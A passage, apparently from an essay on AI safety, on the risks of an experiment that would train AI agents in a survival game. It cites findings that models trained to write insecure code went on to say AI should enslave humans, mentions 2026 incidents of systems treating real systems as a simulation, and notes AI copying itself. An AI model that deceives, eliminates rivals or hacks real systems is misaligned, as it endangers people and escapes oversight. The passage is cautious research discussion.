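The experiment also fixes who the agents are. Cederman built his models partly because realists take states for granted instead of explaining how they formed from smaller units. AI systems could merge, split or copy themselves much more easily than states, and a game between two fixed rivals cannot show whether they would do so instead of fighting.

There is also a case against running part of the experiment, because it would train agents to eliminate rivals, hide their intentions and break promises when that benefits them. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Rewarding a capable model for eliminating its rivals might similarly affect its other behaviour. It could also strengthen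 the tendency, seen in the 2026 hacking incidents, to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

Networks trained from scratch in an abstract game pose little danger, since they have no skills to use outside it. Researchers can also prompt language models to play without rewarding them for attacks. These methods are safer but provide weaker evidence, because small networks are a poor guide to capable systems and prompting cannot show what a model would learn from competing to survive. Researchers should therefore start with the safer methods and train a capable model, if at all, only when the results leave a specific question that nothing else can answer.
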